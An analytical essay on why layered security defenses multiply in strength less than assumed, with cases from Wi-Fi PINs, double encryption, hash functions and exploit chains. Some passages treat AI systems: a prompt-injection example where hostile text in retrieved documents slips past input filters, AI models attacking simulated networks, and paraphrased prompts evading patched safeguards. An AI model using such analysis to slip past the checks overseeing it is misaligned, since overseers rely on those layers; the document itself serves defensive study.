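# When cheap automated search weakens layered defenses

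## Layered defense and the claim that its strength multiplies

Defense in depth is the practice of protecting something with several barriers in series, so that an attack that gets past one still has to get past the next. Each barrier, check or monitor is a layer. A company's computer network might have a firewall at its edge, then passwords, limits on what each account can reach, and staff who watch the activity logs for anything odd. Developers who build products on language models also use layers, such as one program that screens requests to the model and another that screens its answers. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects several official definitions under *defense-in-depth*. In the plainest, from a standard for industrial control systems, the purpose is to make sure that "attacks missed by one technology are caught by another".

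Much of the reputation of layered defense rests on the argument that if each layer stops most attacks, a few layers together should stop nearly all of them, because the chances of getting past each layer multiply. This reasoning is sound under certain premises. Automated search, in which a machine tries many candidate attacks and uses a test of success to guide the next try, makes several of those premises less likely to hold.

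Layered defense began as a military idea. In the First World War, the French and the Germans stopped relying on a single front line and dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, as the historian Thomas Wellock recounts in *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Those responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the metaphor for their own "lines of defense", which ran from sealed fuel rods to a backup for the backup shutdown system. A 1957 US government report on reactor accidents argued that even the destruction of a reactor's core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached", a passage that Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, treats as central to the practice. *Historical Review and Observations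 of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) notes that people have not always used or defined "defense in depth" consistently.

### The multiplication claim

Give each layer a miss rate, q, meaning the share of attacks that it fails to stop. The joint miss rate is the share of attacks that every layer in the stack misses. The multiplication claim is that the second follows from the first by simple multiplication:

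joint miss rate = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying their miss rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one attack in a thousand. Of a thousand attacks, the first layer stops 900, the second stops 90 of the remaining 100, and the third stops nine of the last ten. A fourth layer of the same mediocre quality would cut the rate tenfold, to one in ten thousand.

The claim that strength multiplies is attractive because it means weak layers can combine into a strong defense. A defender can let through only about one attack in a thousand with one layer that misses 0.1% of attacks, three layers that each miss 10%, or ten layers that each miss half (one in 1,024). *Defense in Depth*, a mathematical paper from the RAND Corporation (Lohn, 2019), plots such combinations as curves of constant overall strength, then lays a budget over them. With the price curve that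 Lohn assumes, the best choice is a modest number of medium-strength layers.

Adding layers helps less against a more capable attacker, because each layer's miss rate depends on who is attacking. Ten layers that each miss 99% of a very capable attacker's attempts still let 90% through. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the example of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs, no number of which would stop a state's intelligence service, and concludes that one highly secure layer would be a better purchase. One reader compared the mistake to lining up six children in front of a tank. Another objected that safety engineers add barriers because even good ones are imperfect, never as an excuse for building weak ones. That is a fair description of good practice, but OscarD's reply, that a limited budget still forces a choice between more layers and stronger ones,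 is hard to dispute.

In the tally of a thousand attacks, the second layer's 10% has to be 10% of the hundred attacks that already beat the first layer, and those hundred are hardly a random sample. The formula that always holds multiplies the chance that the first layer misses by the chance that the second misses *given that the first has missed*, and so on down the stack. The multiplication claim replaces each of those conditional chances with the layer's own miss rate against attacks in general. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, defines a barrier's failure rate conditionally, as the chance that the barrier fails when something requires it. It also warns that nobody can in general infer the strength of a stack from the number of barriers in it.

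A worked example from AI products shows how misleading it can be to count layers. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assign made-up but plausible detection rates to the layers around a language model and multiply the resulting miss rates. When a user types in text meant to override the model's instructions, the model refuses 60% of attempts, a filter on incoming requests catches 70% and a filter on outgoing answers catches 50%, so the share getting through falls from 40% to 12% to 6%. When the hostile text is in a document that the model looks up, the incoming filter mostly misses it, and 42% gets through the same three layers. Requests that fetch documents the user has no right to see always pass all three layers, so each miss rate is 1 and their product is also 1. Only a separate access check stops these requests. With both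 filters in place, the example stack also wrongly blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests.

Some security specialists object to assigning probabilities to attacks, because attackers act deliberately rather than by chance. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answer that the attacker does not fully know the system, and its owner does not know how attackers will behave or when the next one will succeed. To the owner, new kinds of intrusion therefore arrive as a random process, even though each one is deliberate. A miss rate in this sense often expresses strength of belief, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that estimating one is hard and relies heavily on expert judgement. They think such estimates are useful mostly for comparing designs, when the comparison holds over a wide range of guesses, and for making experts lay out their arguments for others to criticize.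 That seems right, and it also means that a figure like "one in a thousand" deserves less trust than its precision suggests.

### Three things that people say multiply

Defenders like to say that layers "multiply the difficulty" of an attack, where difficulty can mean a chance, a count or an amount of work. For example, a door might have three keypads, each with its own three-digit code, and give no feedback until all three codes are right. A blind attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each keypad, so it has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening the door, and there are a billion combinations to search. These two figures are equivalent as long as every code is equally likely. If owners choose codes like 123 and 777, there are still a billion combinations, but a good guess is much more likely to succeed.

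The labor each attempt takes, in hours or money, can fall even when the number of possibilities and the chance of success per attempt stay the same. A person who enters one full set of codes every five seconds would need about 158 years to try them all. A machine that tries a thousand sets a second would need less than twelve days.

When an attacker can defeat layers one at a time, the labor adds instead of multiplying. If a skilled intruder needs a week to defeat each of three layers, and each layer stays defeated, the whole job takes three weeks. The labor multiplies only if the attacker has to search the combinations of all the layers at once, as with the keypads, or has to start over after every failure. A defender who shows that each layer takes real effort, and then concludes that three layers take that effort cubed, is wrongly applying a rule about probabilities to labor. This mistake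 matters most for layers that protect mainly through friction, meaning that they require time, skill or tedious work from the attacker.

### What has to be true for the product to hold

Most of the public evidence on layered defense comes from software, so a few software terms are needed here. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to make it do what its owner forbids. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a correction that the software's maker issues to remove a vulnerability. A sandbox runs a program with very few permissions, so that an attacker who takes over the program still cannot reach the rest of the machine. Because the sandbox is a second layer behind the program's own code, an attacker who wants the whole machine may need an exploit chain, which uses several flaws in sequence because no single one reaches the goal.

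The multiplication claim holds for an attack on such a system only under five premises. The best known is independence, which means that the failure of one layer makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. Lohn openly assumes independence as a simplification and relaxes the assumption later in the paper. Littlewood and Strigini give the textbook example of two programs that do the same job and each fail once in a thousand demands. We can conclude that both fail together once in a million demands only if their failures are independent, and Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". Drouin uses pumps to distinguish redundancy, independence and diversity, which people often confuse. Having several pumps is redundancy, giving them separate pipes and rooms makes them independent, and driving one with a motor and another with steam adds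 diversity. The NRC's *Defense in depth* definition includes the word "independent", so engineers in nuclear safety are supposed to achieve independence, whereas people elsewhere tend to assume it. In OscarD's example, a building's alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply, so a single common cause can disable them all.

Each attempt must also start at the first layer. In the tally of a thousand attacks, the third layer stopped nine, and anyone who wanted to try again had to start over at the first. If an attacker who has beaten two layers can instead stay there and keep working on the third, his next try has a one-in-ten chance of success, and the first two layers add no protection against it.

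Multiplying the layers' miss rates also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn, so that the five-hundredth attempt is no better aimed than the first. Littlewood and Strigini limit their random process to *novel* intrusions for this reason, since intruders may exploit a hole intensively between its discovery and its repair. During that time, the miss rate for attacks through the hole is close to 1, whatever the earlier average was. Learning does the most damage when the attacker gets stepwise feedback, meaning information about how far each attempt got. Progress on each layer can then accumulate, and the number of attempts needed shrinks from a product across the layers toward a sum.

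The fourth premise is that attempts are few. One in a thousand is the chance of success per attempt, so an attacker who makes a thousand attempts will succeed once on average. That rate is reassuring for an event that a defender hopes will be rare, such as a serious reactor accident, but much less so for a login page that anyone on the internet can try.

Finally, there must be no route around the layers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all given users unauthorized access to information. Even where security had been an important design goal, flaws in design and construction "provide paths that circumvent the intended access constraints". An attacker who takes such a path faces fewer layers than the designers intended, perhaps none. Saltzer and Schroeder attribute the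 problem to the goal itself, because showing that a system prevents *all* unauthorized use requires anticipating every possible threat. They add that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

These premises are easy to overlook because the idea comes from nuclear safety. Accidents don't adapt to the defenses they meet, so the premises about fresh starts, learning and number of attempts mostly hold without effort, and engineers can concentrate on independence. But a person, or a search program that a person runs, can attack all five premises.

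### Blockade and delay

Layers can also be useful when every one of them eventually fails. Lohn distinguishes two strategies that go by the same name. In a blockade, the defender wants enough layers that at least one stops each attacker, so a layer's value depends on how likely it is to fail. In a delay strategy, the defender assumes the layers will fail and wants them to slow the attacker down until someone notices and removes him. A layer's value then depends on how long it takes to break, how visible the attacker is in the meantime, and how well the defender can restore it. A password can serve either strategy, with a blockade depending on how likely an attacker is to guess, discover or bypass it and a delay strategy depending on how long that takes.

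The multiplication claim treats each layer as a barrier. The 1957 reactor report did the same, with two further lines that must both fail before anyone outside is harmed. Armies have more often used depth to delay an enemy, giving up ground so that the advance loses momentum and a counterattack can reach it. Official advice on computer security leans toward this military use of depth. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems, justifies multiple controls by saying that they raise the adversary's "work factor", meaning the labor an attack takes, and make detection more likely. The passage does not give the share of attacks that all the controls together would miss.

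In Lohn's model of an attacker who covers his tracks, the chance of staying unseen through the whole stack is the product of the chances at each layer. Each chance depends on how long the layer delays the attacker compared with how quickly the defender spots intruders. If a layer takes a person two weeks to get through and a machine one hour, the defender has only an hour to notice the machine, even though the layer looks the same on the network diagram in both cases.

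## How feedback turns a product into a sum

The door with three keypads was hard to open because it gave no sign of progress until all three codes were right. Suppose the owner adds a green light to each keypad that comes on and stays on once its code is correct. A burglar can now try up to a thousand codes on the first keypad, then do the same on the second and third. The codes are as long as before, but he needs at most 3,000 tries instead of a billion.

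### The arithmetic of partial progress

Let p be the chance that one attempt gets past a layer (the q of the multiplication claim), and suppose it is the same for every attempt. Let E be the expected number of attempts until the first success. The attacker makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and he still needs E more on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. A layer that misses 1% of attempts therefore takes 100 attempts on average to get past.

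If the attacker can test only the whole stack, an attempt succeeds only when it gets past every layer at once. With independent layers, that chance is the product of the separate chances, so:

expected attempts = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

If he can see each success and keep it, he faces the layers one at a time, and the expected numbers add:

expected attempts = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ

Getting past four layers that each miss 1% of attempts takes an average of 100 million attempts without feedback from each layer, and 400 with it. A fifth such layer would raise those averages to 10 billion and 500. These figures assume that attempts succeed at random. Trying the codes on a list without repeating any takes about half as many attempts on average, and published figures for codes and keys are often for the longest possible search.

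Feedback may also come after only some of the layers. The attempts needed then multiply within each group of layers that the attacker must get through without feedback, and the totals for the groups add. If he learns how he is doing only after the second and fourth layers, he needs 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 attempts, which is 99.98% fewer than if he got feedback only after the fourth.

The largest term dominates a sum like this. Suppose three layers miss 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts. An attacker without feedback needs a million attempts on average, while one with full feedback needs 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110, most of them on the strongest layer. So against an attacker who can keep his progress, a stack protects little better than its strongest layer alone. This adds to OscarD's case for spending a limited budget on one very secure layer.

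Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models an attacker who learns in this way. In the extreme version, each layer stops the first probe, the attacker then knows how to beat it, and it stays broken, so n layers take 2n attempts. In the general version, a layer may need many tries before it breaks for the first time, and the total is:

N = n(1 − p)/p

This formula counts only the failed attempts. Adding the n successful ones gives n/p, the same sum as before, so getting through our four layers takes 396 failures and four successes. Lohn gives two examples with the same average miss rate. Two layers that each miss 2% take 98 failed attempts, while a pair that miss 1% and 3% take 131, because the harder layer adds more attempts than the easier one removes. Lohn therefore treats equal layers as the cautious assumption for a defender.

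Lohn also models attempts that are varied but don't build on one another. Ten layers that each miss 43% of such attempts keep the chance of any breach in five attempts to one in a thousand. By the same formula, 25 of these layers would do as well against a million attempts. An attacker who learns from each attempt would get through all 25 in about 58. In Lohn's model, extra layers still help against this attacker, but only because they require more attempts, each of which is another chance to catch the attacker.

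### Three textbook cases

The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, introduced Wi-Fi Protected Setup in 2007 to make home networks easier to set up. One version let a person join a network by typing the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum that anyone can work out from the other seven, so there are 10 million possible PINs. *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* (Viehböck, 2011) disclosed that routers checked the PIN in two halves, and that an attacker could tell from their replies whether the first half was right. The first half has 10,000 possibilities and the second, with its checksum, has 1,000, so an attacker needs at most 11,000 attempts.

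The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), gives the same count and traces the problem to the specification itself rather than to any one manufacturer's mistake. Both documents compare the 11,000 with 100 million, which slightly overstates the effect of the feedback, because the checksum alone would have cut the search tenfold, to 10 million. The feedback cut it by a further factor of about 900.

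At the 1.3 seconds per attempt that Viehböck assumes, 11,000 attempts take just under four hours, and 10 million would take about five months. Some routers had no limit on wrong guesses. Viehböck calculates that a one-hour lockout after every five failures would lengthen the longest search to about 92 days, and warns that a determined attacker might still succeed, since routers typically run for months. If the router had checked the whole PIN at once, the same lockout would have lengthened the search to almost 230 years. The lockout adds the same delay per attempt in both cases, so its protection depends on how many attempts the attacker needs.

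In the Wi-Fi case the router supplied the feedback, but an attacker can sometimes produce it himself. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US federal cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Encrypting a message twice with two independent keys gives 2¹¹² possible pairs. *On the Security of Multiple Encryption*, a chapter of Merkle's thesis (1979), describes an attack that he credits to Diffie and Hellman. Someone who has a message in both plain and encrypted form can search for the two keys separately, by encrypting the plain form with every possible first key, decrypting the encrypted form with every possible second key, and looking for matching results. That takes 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ operations, so the second key doubles the work instead of multiplying it by 72 quadrillion. Merkle attributes the weakness to a key that separates into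 "two halves which did not interact".

But the attacker has to store his partial results. Diffie and Hellman had estimated that a machine to do the computing in about a day would cost $20 million, and Merkle estimated that enough magnetic tape to hold the results would cost about $60 billion. Van Oorschot and Wiener (1996), in *Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications*, still considered that much memory impractical, and devised an attack that needs much less memory but more computing. They estimated that a $10 million machine could recover a pair of DES keys this way in about four years.

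Cryptographers measure security in bits, with each extra bit doubling the attacker's work. A second layer of encryption would add 56 bits if the work of breaking each layer multiplied, and one bit if it only added. Van Oorschot and Wiener put the gain at 17 bits, a factor of about 131,000. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* (Wiener, 2003) counts the attacker's memory and wiring as well as computing, and also finds a gain between the two extremes. If breaking single encryption takes effort n, a full product would make double encryption take n². Wiener's figures, which ignore constant factors, are n^(6/5) for the better attack and n^(4/3) for the simpler one. Double encryption therefore adds some security, but only a tiny part of what multiplication would give.

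A third encryption helps only if it has its own key. Merkle reports that three independent keys would require about 2¹¹² operations, so a defender needs three layers to get the strength he expected from two. Another proposal was to encrypt three times with only two keys, reusing the first key at the end. Merkle and Hellman (1981), in *On the security of multiple encryption*, found that an attacker who can choose which messages the system encrypts could break this scheme with about 2⁵⁶ operations and as many words of memory, so by that measure the third layer added almost nothing.

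The last case concerns hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. A good one makes it very hard to find a collision, meaning two different messages with the same fingerprint. For a 160-bit fingerprint, finding a collision by trial takes about 2⁸⁰ computations. A designer who wants more security might compute two different fingerprints of each message and join them end to end, so that a forger has to find two messages that match on both. With two 160-bit functions, this should take 2¹⁶⁰ computations, the product of 2⁸⁰ and 2⁸⁰. A standard handbook of cryptography said one could hope for roughly this.

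In 2004 Joux, in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, proved the hope false for any pair in which at least one function is iterated, meaning it processes the message block by block. Almost all hash functions in use were of this type, as Hoch and Shamir note in *Breaking the ICE*. By Joux's formula, finding a collision in two joined 160-bit functions takes on the order of 160 × 2⁸⁰ + 2⁸⁰ computations, or about 2⁸⁷. With three iterated functions it takes about 2⁹⁵, whereas the product would be 2²⁴⁰. Joux advises assuming that a joined pair is only about as secure as the better function, which fits the rule that the largest term dominates a sum.

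This result is useful for thinking about layers because the attack works even when the two functions are unrelated, as when one is an ideal random function. Engineers who worry about the multiplication claim usually worry that the layers aren't independent. Here the functions are fully independent and the claim still fails, because the attacker can keep his progress against one function while he works on the other.

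Merkle's and Joux's papers suggest similar remedies that stop the attacker from working on one part at a time. Merkle recommends that all the bits of a key affect the encryption repeatedly and in a complex way. The designers of the hash function RIPEMD proposed having two parallel computations repeatedly swap part of their contents, and Joux found that this defeats his attack completely. Layers linked in this way are harder to analyze separately, but they force the attacker to deal with them together.

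### What the collapse depends on

The numbers of attempts needed to get past each layer add instead of multiplying only if the attacker can see partial progress. If a login page gives the same reply whether the name or the password is wrong, the reply doesn't help an attacker find them separately. Automation makes partial progress easier to see because a program can record every result and compare thousands of them, including differences too small or tedious for a person to track.

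The attempts must also differ from one another. Lohn points out that older forms of automation, such as worms (programs that spread themselves) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), make huge numbers of attempts that are mostly the same. If a target's defenses stop one copy, they will typically stop them all, so a million copies may amount to one real attempt. Lohn expects AI to supply varied attempts on a large scale, which the formula 1/p assumes.

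Progress also has to last. An intruder who has learned a guard's password can use it again, but one who slipped past while the guard looked away needs to be lucky again next time. If every success depends on fresh luck and every failure sends the attacker back to the start, four layers with a 1% chance of getting through each still take 100 million attempts, even if he can see where each attempt failed. Much of an attacker's progress against software is knowledge, which he can reuse. A flaw that works today usually keeps working until someone patches it, and a program can store what it has found, repeat it exactly and pass it to other programs. Storage was the main obstacle for the attack on double encryption, so cheaper memory makes it easier to keep progress.

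An attacker also benefits from practicing on a copy of the system, where no alarm sounds and nothing locks him out. People who attack ciphers and hash functions do nearly all their searching on their own computers. The Wi-Fi attacker had to try his guesses on the real router, and the count still fell from 10 million to 11,000, so the reduction doesn't strictly require a copy. But a copy can determine whether the attacker gets to finish, because the owner of a live system has 400 chances to notice 400 attempts and no chance to notice attempts made on a copy.

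Automation helps attackers most when they practice on a copy of the target, since a machine can run many copies at once and reset each one after a failure. How much this practice helps depends on how closely the copy resembles the target. Anyone can install and study a widely used program, but a particular company's settings are harder to reproduce, and the copy may lack the company's secret keys and the habits of the people who read its logs. An attacker can therefore practice getting past some layers in private but still has to face others for the first time on the real system.

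### Building an exploit chain and using it

An exploit chain involves both addition and multiplication. The work of building the links adds up, as it does for any attacker who can defeat layers one at a time, so a team that needs a month for each link needs four months to build four.

When someone uses the finished chain, however, every link has to work in the same run. If each link works 90% of the time and failures are independent, a four-link chain works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of the time. A ten-link chain would work only 35% of the time. So the multiplication claim has the right form for the chain's reliability in use, even though it is wrong about the labor of building it.

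The product in the reliability calculation is much less reassuring to the defender than the one in the original claim, because its factors are the large chances that a tested exploit works again. The original claim multiplies the small chances that an untested attack gets past each layer, so four layers with a 1% chance each give one in 100 million. If failed runs go unnoticed and don't harm the attacker's position, a chain that works 66% of the time needs about one and a half runs on average.

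Small changes in each link's reliability have a large effect on the reliability of the whole chain. If all four links improve from 90% to 99%, the chain improves from 66% to 96%. A defender who could cut each link to 50% would reduce the chain to 6%. These figures are illustrative, and only tests of working chains can show what reliability attackers achieve.

Independence is also a poor assumption for the links of a chain, and correlated failures can help the attacker. If all four links fail on the same 10% of machines, perhaps because those machines run a different version of the software, the chain works on the other 90%. An attacker who can find out which version a machine runs can avoid the machines where the chain fails. He could identify the problem versions in advance by running automated tests on copies of each one, and then try to repair weak links before using the chain on anyone.

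## Many attempts, alarms and repair

Cheap automated search lets an attacker make more attempts and learn more from each one, but layered defenses can withstand both. If the attempts don't build on one another, a few extra layers offset an enormous increase in their number. If they do, the attacker still needs hundreds of attempts, any of which could set off an alarm. Lohn develops both arguments, and together they are the best reason to think that layered defenses will keep working against cheap search.

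### More layers against more attempts

Suppose that n independent layers each let through a share p of attempts. One attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ and fails with probability 1 − pⁿ. If the attempts are also independent of one another, N of them all fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)^N. The chance L of at least one breach is therefore:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

As long as a breach is unlikely, L is close to N × pⁿ. Doubling the number of attempts, N, doubles the risk, and adding one more layer to the existing n multiplies it by p. Lohn derived this equation in 2019 for N separate attackers, and in 2025 applied it to the huge numbers of varied attempts that AI might make possible.

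To cancel a million-fold rise in attempts, the defender needs k new layers, where pᵏ is one in a million:

k = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1/p)

If each layer misses 10% of attempts, k is 6. If each misses 43%, as in Lohn's example of weak layers, k is about 16. Each added layer multiplies the attacker's cost but adds a fixed amount to the defender's, so even very cheap attempts need not favor the attacker. The defender needs far more new layers when they are poor, 131 if each misses 90% of attempts and 1,375 if each misses 99%.

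The layers also have to be independent. Lohn's 2019 paper relaxes this assumption with a dependence factor, f, so that every layer after the first misses a share f × p of the attempts that reach it. If p is 10% and f is 3, each new layer misses 30%, and it takes about 12 new layers instead of 6 to offset a million-fold rise in attempts. If f is 10, perhaps because the layers share a common cause of failure, each new layer misses everything the first one missed, so adding layers doesn't help.

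Lohn found in 2019 that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than dependence among layers hurts. The defender loses that advantage if automated search makes attempts more varied.

### Attempts and paths

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), an industry paper, uses almost the same algebra to argue that attackers have the advantage. An attacker may have many paths to a target, each with its own layers, and has to get past every layer on just one path. In the paper, the chance of a breach is one minus the chance that every path fails. If all the paths have equally good layers, this is Lohn's equation with N as the number of paths instead of attempts. If each path has three layers that each miss 10% of attacks, a single path succeeds one time in a thousand, and 100 paths give a 9.5% chance of a breach.

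By the same arithmetic, a fourth layer across all 100 paths would cut that chance to 1%, as much as closing 90 of them would. The disagreement is therefore about whether a defender can put a new layer across every path, not about the mathematics. In the Alliance's example, attacks on a company's data succeed one time in a billion by one route, and 0.045% of the time by another that runs through a developer's personal computer. Adding layers to the first route would barely change the total. The paper therefore recommends deleting paths, by removing unneeded connections and permissions, before strengthening the layers on the paths that remain.

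The Alliance describes its model as conceptual rather than predictive and compares it to the Drake Equation, which multiplies rough guesses to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy. The model's miss rates come from practitioners' experience, not measurement. Lohn's numbers are also illustrative, so neither paper can establish who has the advantage in practice. But the Alliance's point about weak paths seriously qualifies the case for adding a few more layers, since an attacker who can search cheaply is more likely to find the weakest path.

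### Slowing the attacker down

Similar arithmetic applies to a delay strategy, in which the defender expects every layer to fail and hopes to catch the attacker first. Let τ be the time an attacker takes to get through a layer, and let λ be the rate at which defenders spot intruders, so that spotting one takes 1/λ on average. If an intruder is no easier to spot in one hour than in the next, he gets through a single layer unseen with probability e^(−λτ). For n layers:

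chance of staying unseen = e^(−λτn)

For example, if the attacker takes a day per layer and the defenders take a day on average to notice him, then λτ is 1 and he has a 0.7% chance of getting through five layers unseen. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, both times fall to 2.4 hours, so λτ is still 1 and his chance is still 0.7%.

The number of attempts does increase, because an attacker who finishes or gets caught ten times sooner can start ten times as often. Risk again grows in proportion to the number of attempts but falls exponentially with the number of layers, so the defender can compensate with a few more layers. When λτ is 1, offsetting a tenfold speedup on both sides takes two or three more layers, and offsetting a million-fold speedup takes about 14.

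A speedup on only one side is far more serious. If the attacker becomes ten times faster and the defenders don't, λτ falls to 0.1, the attacker's chance of getting through five layers undetected rises to 61%, and the defenders would need 50 layers to bring that chance back to 0.7%. Lohn gives several reasons to doubt that AI will have such a one-sided effect. Software already does much of the scanning, disks encrypt no faster when an AI gives the command, and an attacker who sends a fraudulent email still has to wait for someone to fall for it. Defenders can also deliberately slow attacks by requiring a person's approval for risky actions or locking accounts. These points are fair, but they mostly concern steps that were already fast or that wait on people. They give less reason to doubt that AI will speed up the skilled work between those steps, such as figuring out an unfamiliar network.

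### Alarms against an attacker who learns

An attacker who keeps his progress needs, on average, n(1 − p)/p failed attempts to break all n layers. Lohn adds a chance d that each of these attempts exposes him. Once exposed, he loses everything, since the defenders throw him out and repair each layer that he had broken. If N_A attackers try this separately, the chance that at least one finishes unseen is:

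L = 1 − [1 − (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)]^N_A

When p and d are small, each attacker's chance is roughly e^(−nd/p), so the expected number of successful attackers is roughly N_A × e^(−nd/p). The defender needs this number to be well below one. Taking logarithms gives Lohn's condition for a workable defense:

nd/p − ln(N_A) > 1

The first term is about the number of alarms a typical attacker would set off if never stopped. It has to exceed the logarithm of the number of attackers, which grows very slowly as attackers are added. Barely meeting the condition is not enough, because a left side of exactly 1 still means a breach chance of about 31%. A left side of 3 lowers that chance to 5%, and a left side of 7 lowers it to 0.1%.

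Lohn's example has 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break on average, a 5% chance of detection per attempt, and 100,000 attackers. An average attacker fails 19 times per layer, or 285 times in all. The probability that he avoids detection throughout is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million. Across 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is 4.4%. Doubling the layers would reduce that chance to about two in 100 million.

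This calculation assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of attempts. Real attackers would vary in luck, and those who got through would mostly be the ones who needed far fewer than 285. We can account for this by treating each layer as a race between breaking it and getting caught, which the attacker wins with probability p/(p + d − pd), or 51% here. About one attacker in 22,400 would win all 15 races, so 100,000 attackers would produce four or five breaches on average, with about a 99% chance of at least one.

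This correction invalidates the example but not the argument. It takes 22 layers instead of 15 to bring the chance of a breach below 5%, and each further layer still roughly halves the number of successful attackers. The multiplication claim also still applies to detection. Stepwise feedback makes the attacker's work add up across the layers instead of multiplying, but if every attempt risks detection, his chances of staying unseen still multiply. Better alarms therefore help a great deal. If the chance of detection per attempt rose from 5% to 20%, ten layers would give the same protection as 22.

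Lohn's May 2026 version of the paper, prepared for the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, has the same equations and example as the April 2025 preprint. The published argument for adding a few more layers is therefore still based on the average attacker.

### Alarms that someone acts on

In Lohn's model, d is the chance that an attempt leads the defender to expel the attacker, so an alert that nobody reads doesn't count. According to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of the cases it investigated in 2025. An outside party told them in another 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%, often to demand a ransom. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days. These figures show that alarms fail often enough to matter, but they don't measure d, because an attack that an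 alarm stops in its first minute rarely leads to an investigation.

Tests of AI attackers have only begun to fill the gap. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. But AISI notes that its test networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger alerts. In Lohn's terms, d was zero, so the results are evidence of how well AI can break layers but don't test whether it can do so unnoticed.

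More layers also produce more false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models three independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless events and together flag 14.3%. At the same rate, the 22 layers in the corrected example would flag about 68% of harmless events. Lohn answers that AI could investigate many of these alerts, which would let defenders keep their alarms sensitive. Otherwise, they would have to make each alarm less sensitive as they added layers, so d would fall as n rose.

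Having people check every alert also has a drawback, because they may dismiss real attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues model an analyst who wrongly dismisses one real attack in ten. When analysts review all alerts instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks the system catches also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. This result depends on the assumption that the system blocks whatever it flags when no person steps in. All of the model's parameters are illustrative.

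### Repairs that hold

Lohn also assumes that once defenders detect an attack, their logs reveal every layer the attacker has broken and they repair them all. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) show how much this assumption matters. They pitted AI attackers against AI defenders on cyber ranges, which are networks built for practicing attack and defense. Without a defender, attackers achieved between 41% and 100% of their goals, depending on the network. Active defenders cut that to between 0% and 55%.

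On one simulated company network, a small defending model detected the attacker ten times sooner than a larger model did. But it never replaced the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of machines it was supposed to protect. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the smaller model, so they had little reason to exaggerate this failure.

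The network may matter more than the defender. In 20 later trials, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, gave AI defenders a 30-minute head start. The attackers compromised the company network in all ten of its trials, but all ten on a military-style network ended in a successful defense or a stalemate. The outcome was the same whichever of two models was defending. Because the trials used only two networks, they can't show which features of the military-style one made the difference.

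Human defenders also struggle to repair systems completely. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders who install programs on network equipment that give them hidden access and routinely survive standard cleanup and restarts. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving one such program, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder, the records that would show which layers he broke are gone.

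In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) consider a system with a fixed number of possible attacks, where each attack that still works has at least some fixed minimum chance of being found in every round of testing. If every fix works and no later change undoes it, the defender will eventually stop all the attacks. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of this. Both conditions on fixes are hard to meet in AI systems, because blocking one hostile prompt may leave its paraphrases working and further training can weaken earlier safeguards. If the system keeps gaining abilities, the list of attacks also keeps growing, so there may never be a time when the defender has stopped all of them, even if it eventually stops each one.

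Repairs are much more effective when they remove a cause instead of a single attack. Majumdar and Chavan give a formula for a tester who samples attacks at random. By that formula, fixing 1,000 attacks one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair stops a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds.

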